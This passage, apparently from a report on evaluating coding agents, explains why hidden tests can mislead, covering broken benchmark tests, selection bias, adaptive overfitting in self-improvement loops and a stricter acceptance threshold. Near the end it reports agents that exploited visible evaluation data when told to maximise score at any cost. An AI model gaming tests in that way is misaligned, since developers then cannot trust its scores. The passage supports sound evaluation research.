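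The hidden tests may be wrong. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the benchmark problems OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. An honest agent can fail such tests, and an agent that passes them may have seen the expected solution in training.

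A correct hidden test also becomes less reliable once its results guide training or selection. Suppose a developer has eight versions of a program, each with a 54% chance of passing any one of 93 hidden tests. If all the results are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 7 points above 54% on average, even though no version is better than the others. The developer who picks it will think the program has improved.

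Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify two further problems in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that arise when an agent repeatedly proposes changes to a system and a fixed set of tests decides which to accept. Each round adds another chance for an error. Later proposals also build on earlier results from the same tests, so they gradually adapt to those tests even if the agent never sees them.

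Their remedy is to tell the agent only whether it accepted a change, and to demand stronger evidence as the search goes on. Suppose the agent offers K candidates in each round and the developer has accepted p changes before round t. The chance of error that the method allows for each comparison is

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

α is the allowed chance of any false acceptance in the whole search, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. Together, the last two factors count all the candidates the agent could offer across every possible history of decisions.

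With α = 0.05 and eight candidates per round, the allowed chance of error is 1 in 640 in the first round. In the tenth round, after two acceptances, it is about 1 in 490 million. To meet the tenth-round standard, a new version would have to pass about 30 tests that the current version fails and fail none that the current version passes. A set of 93 tests would seldom provide such strong evidence.

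Sun and colleagues tried the method on a task with 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation examples. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements. Their method accepted no such changes, and its final system was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

Reusing a test set often does less harm in practice than theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop machine learning models on eight datasets. Agents that saw only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. The successful strategies were also simple enough that a new agent could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token summary, which can hold little information about quirks of the test set.

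The harm was much greater when agents could see the evaluation data and were told to maximise the score no matter what. In that setting, they scored more than 10% better on the evaluation data than on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Bertran and colleagues also calculate how far a score from a reused evaluation set could be from the true value when agents get only yes-or-no feedback. With 5,000 evaluation examples, the score after 50 attempts and seven improvements is within 4.7 points of the true value, with 95% confidence. If the 93 hidden tests of a typical SpecBench task were a random sample of possible uses, the same formula would give a margin of about 34 points. Developers who have used a hidden set to guide their work can still get a reliable score from a final set they have not used. If they change the agent because of that score, they will need new tests for the next check.
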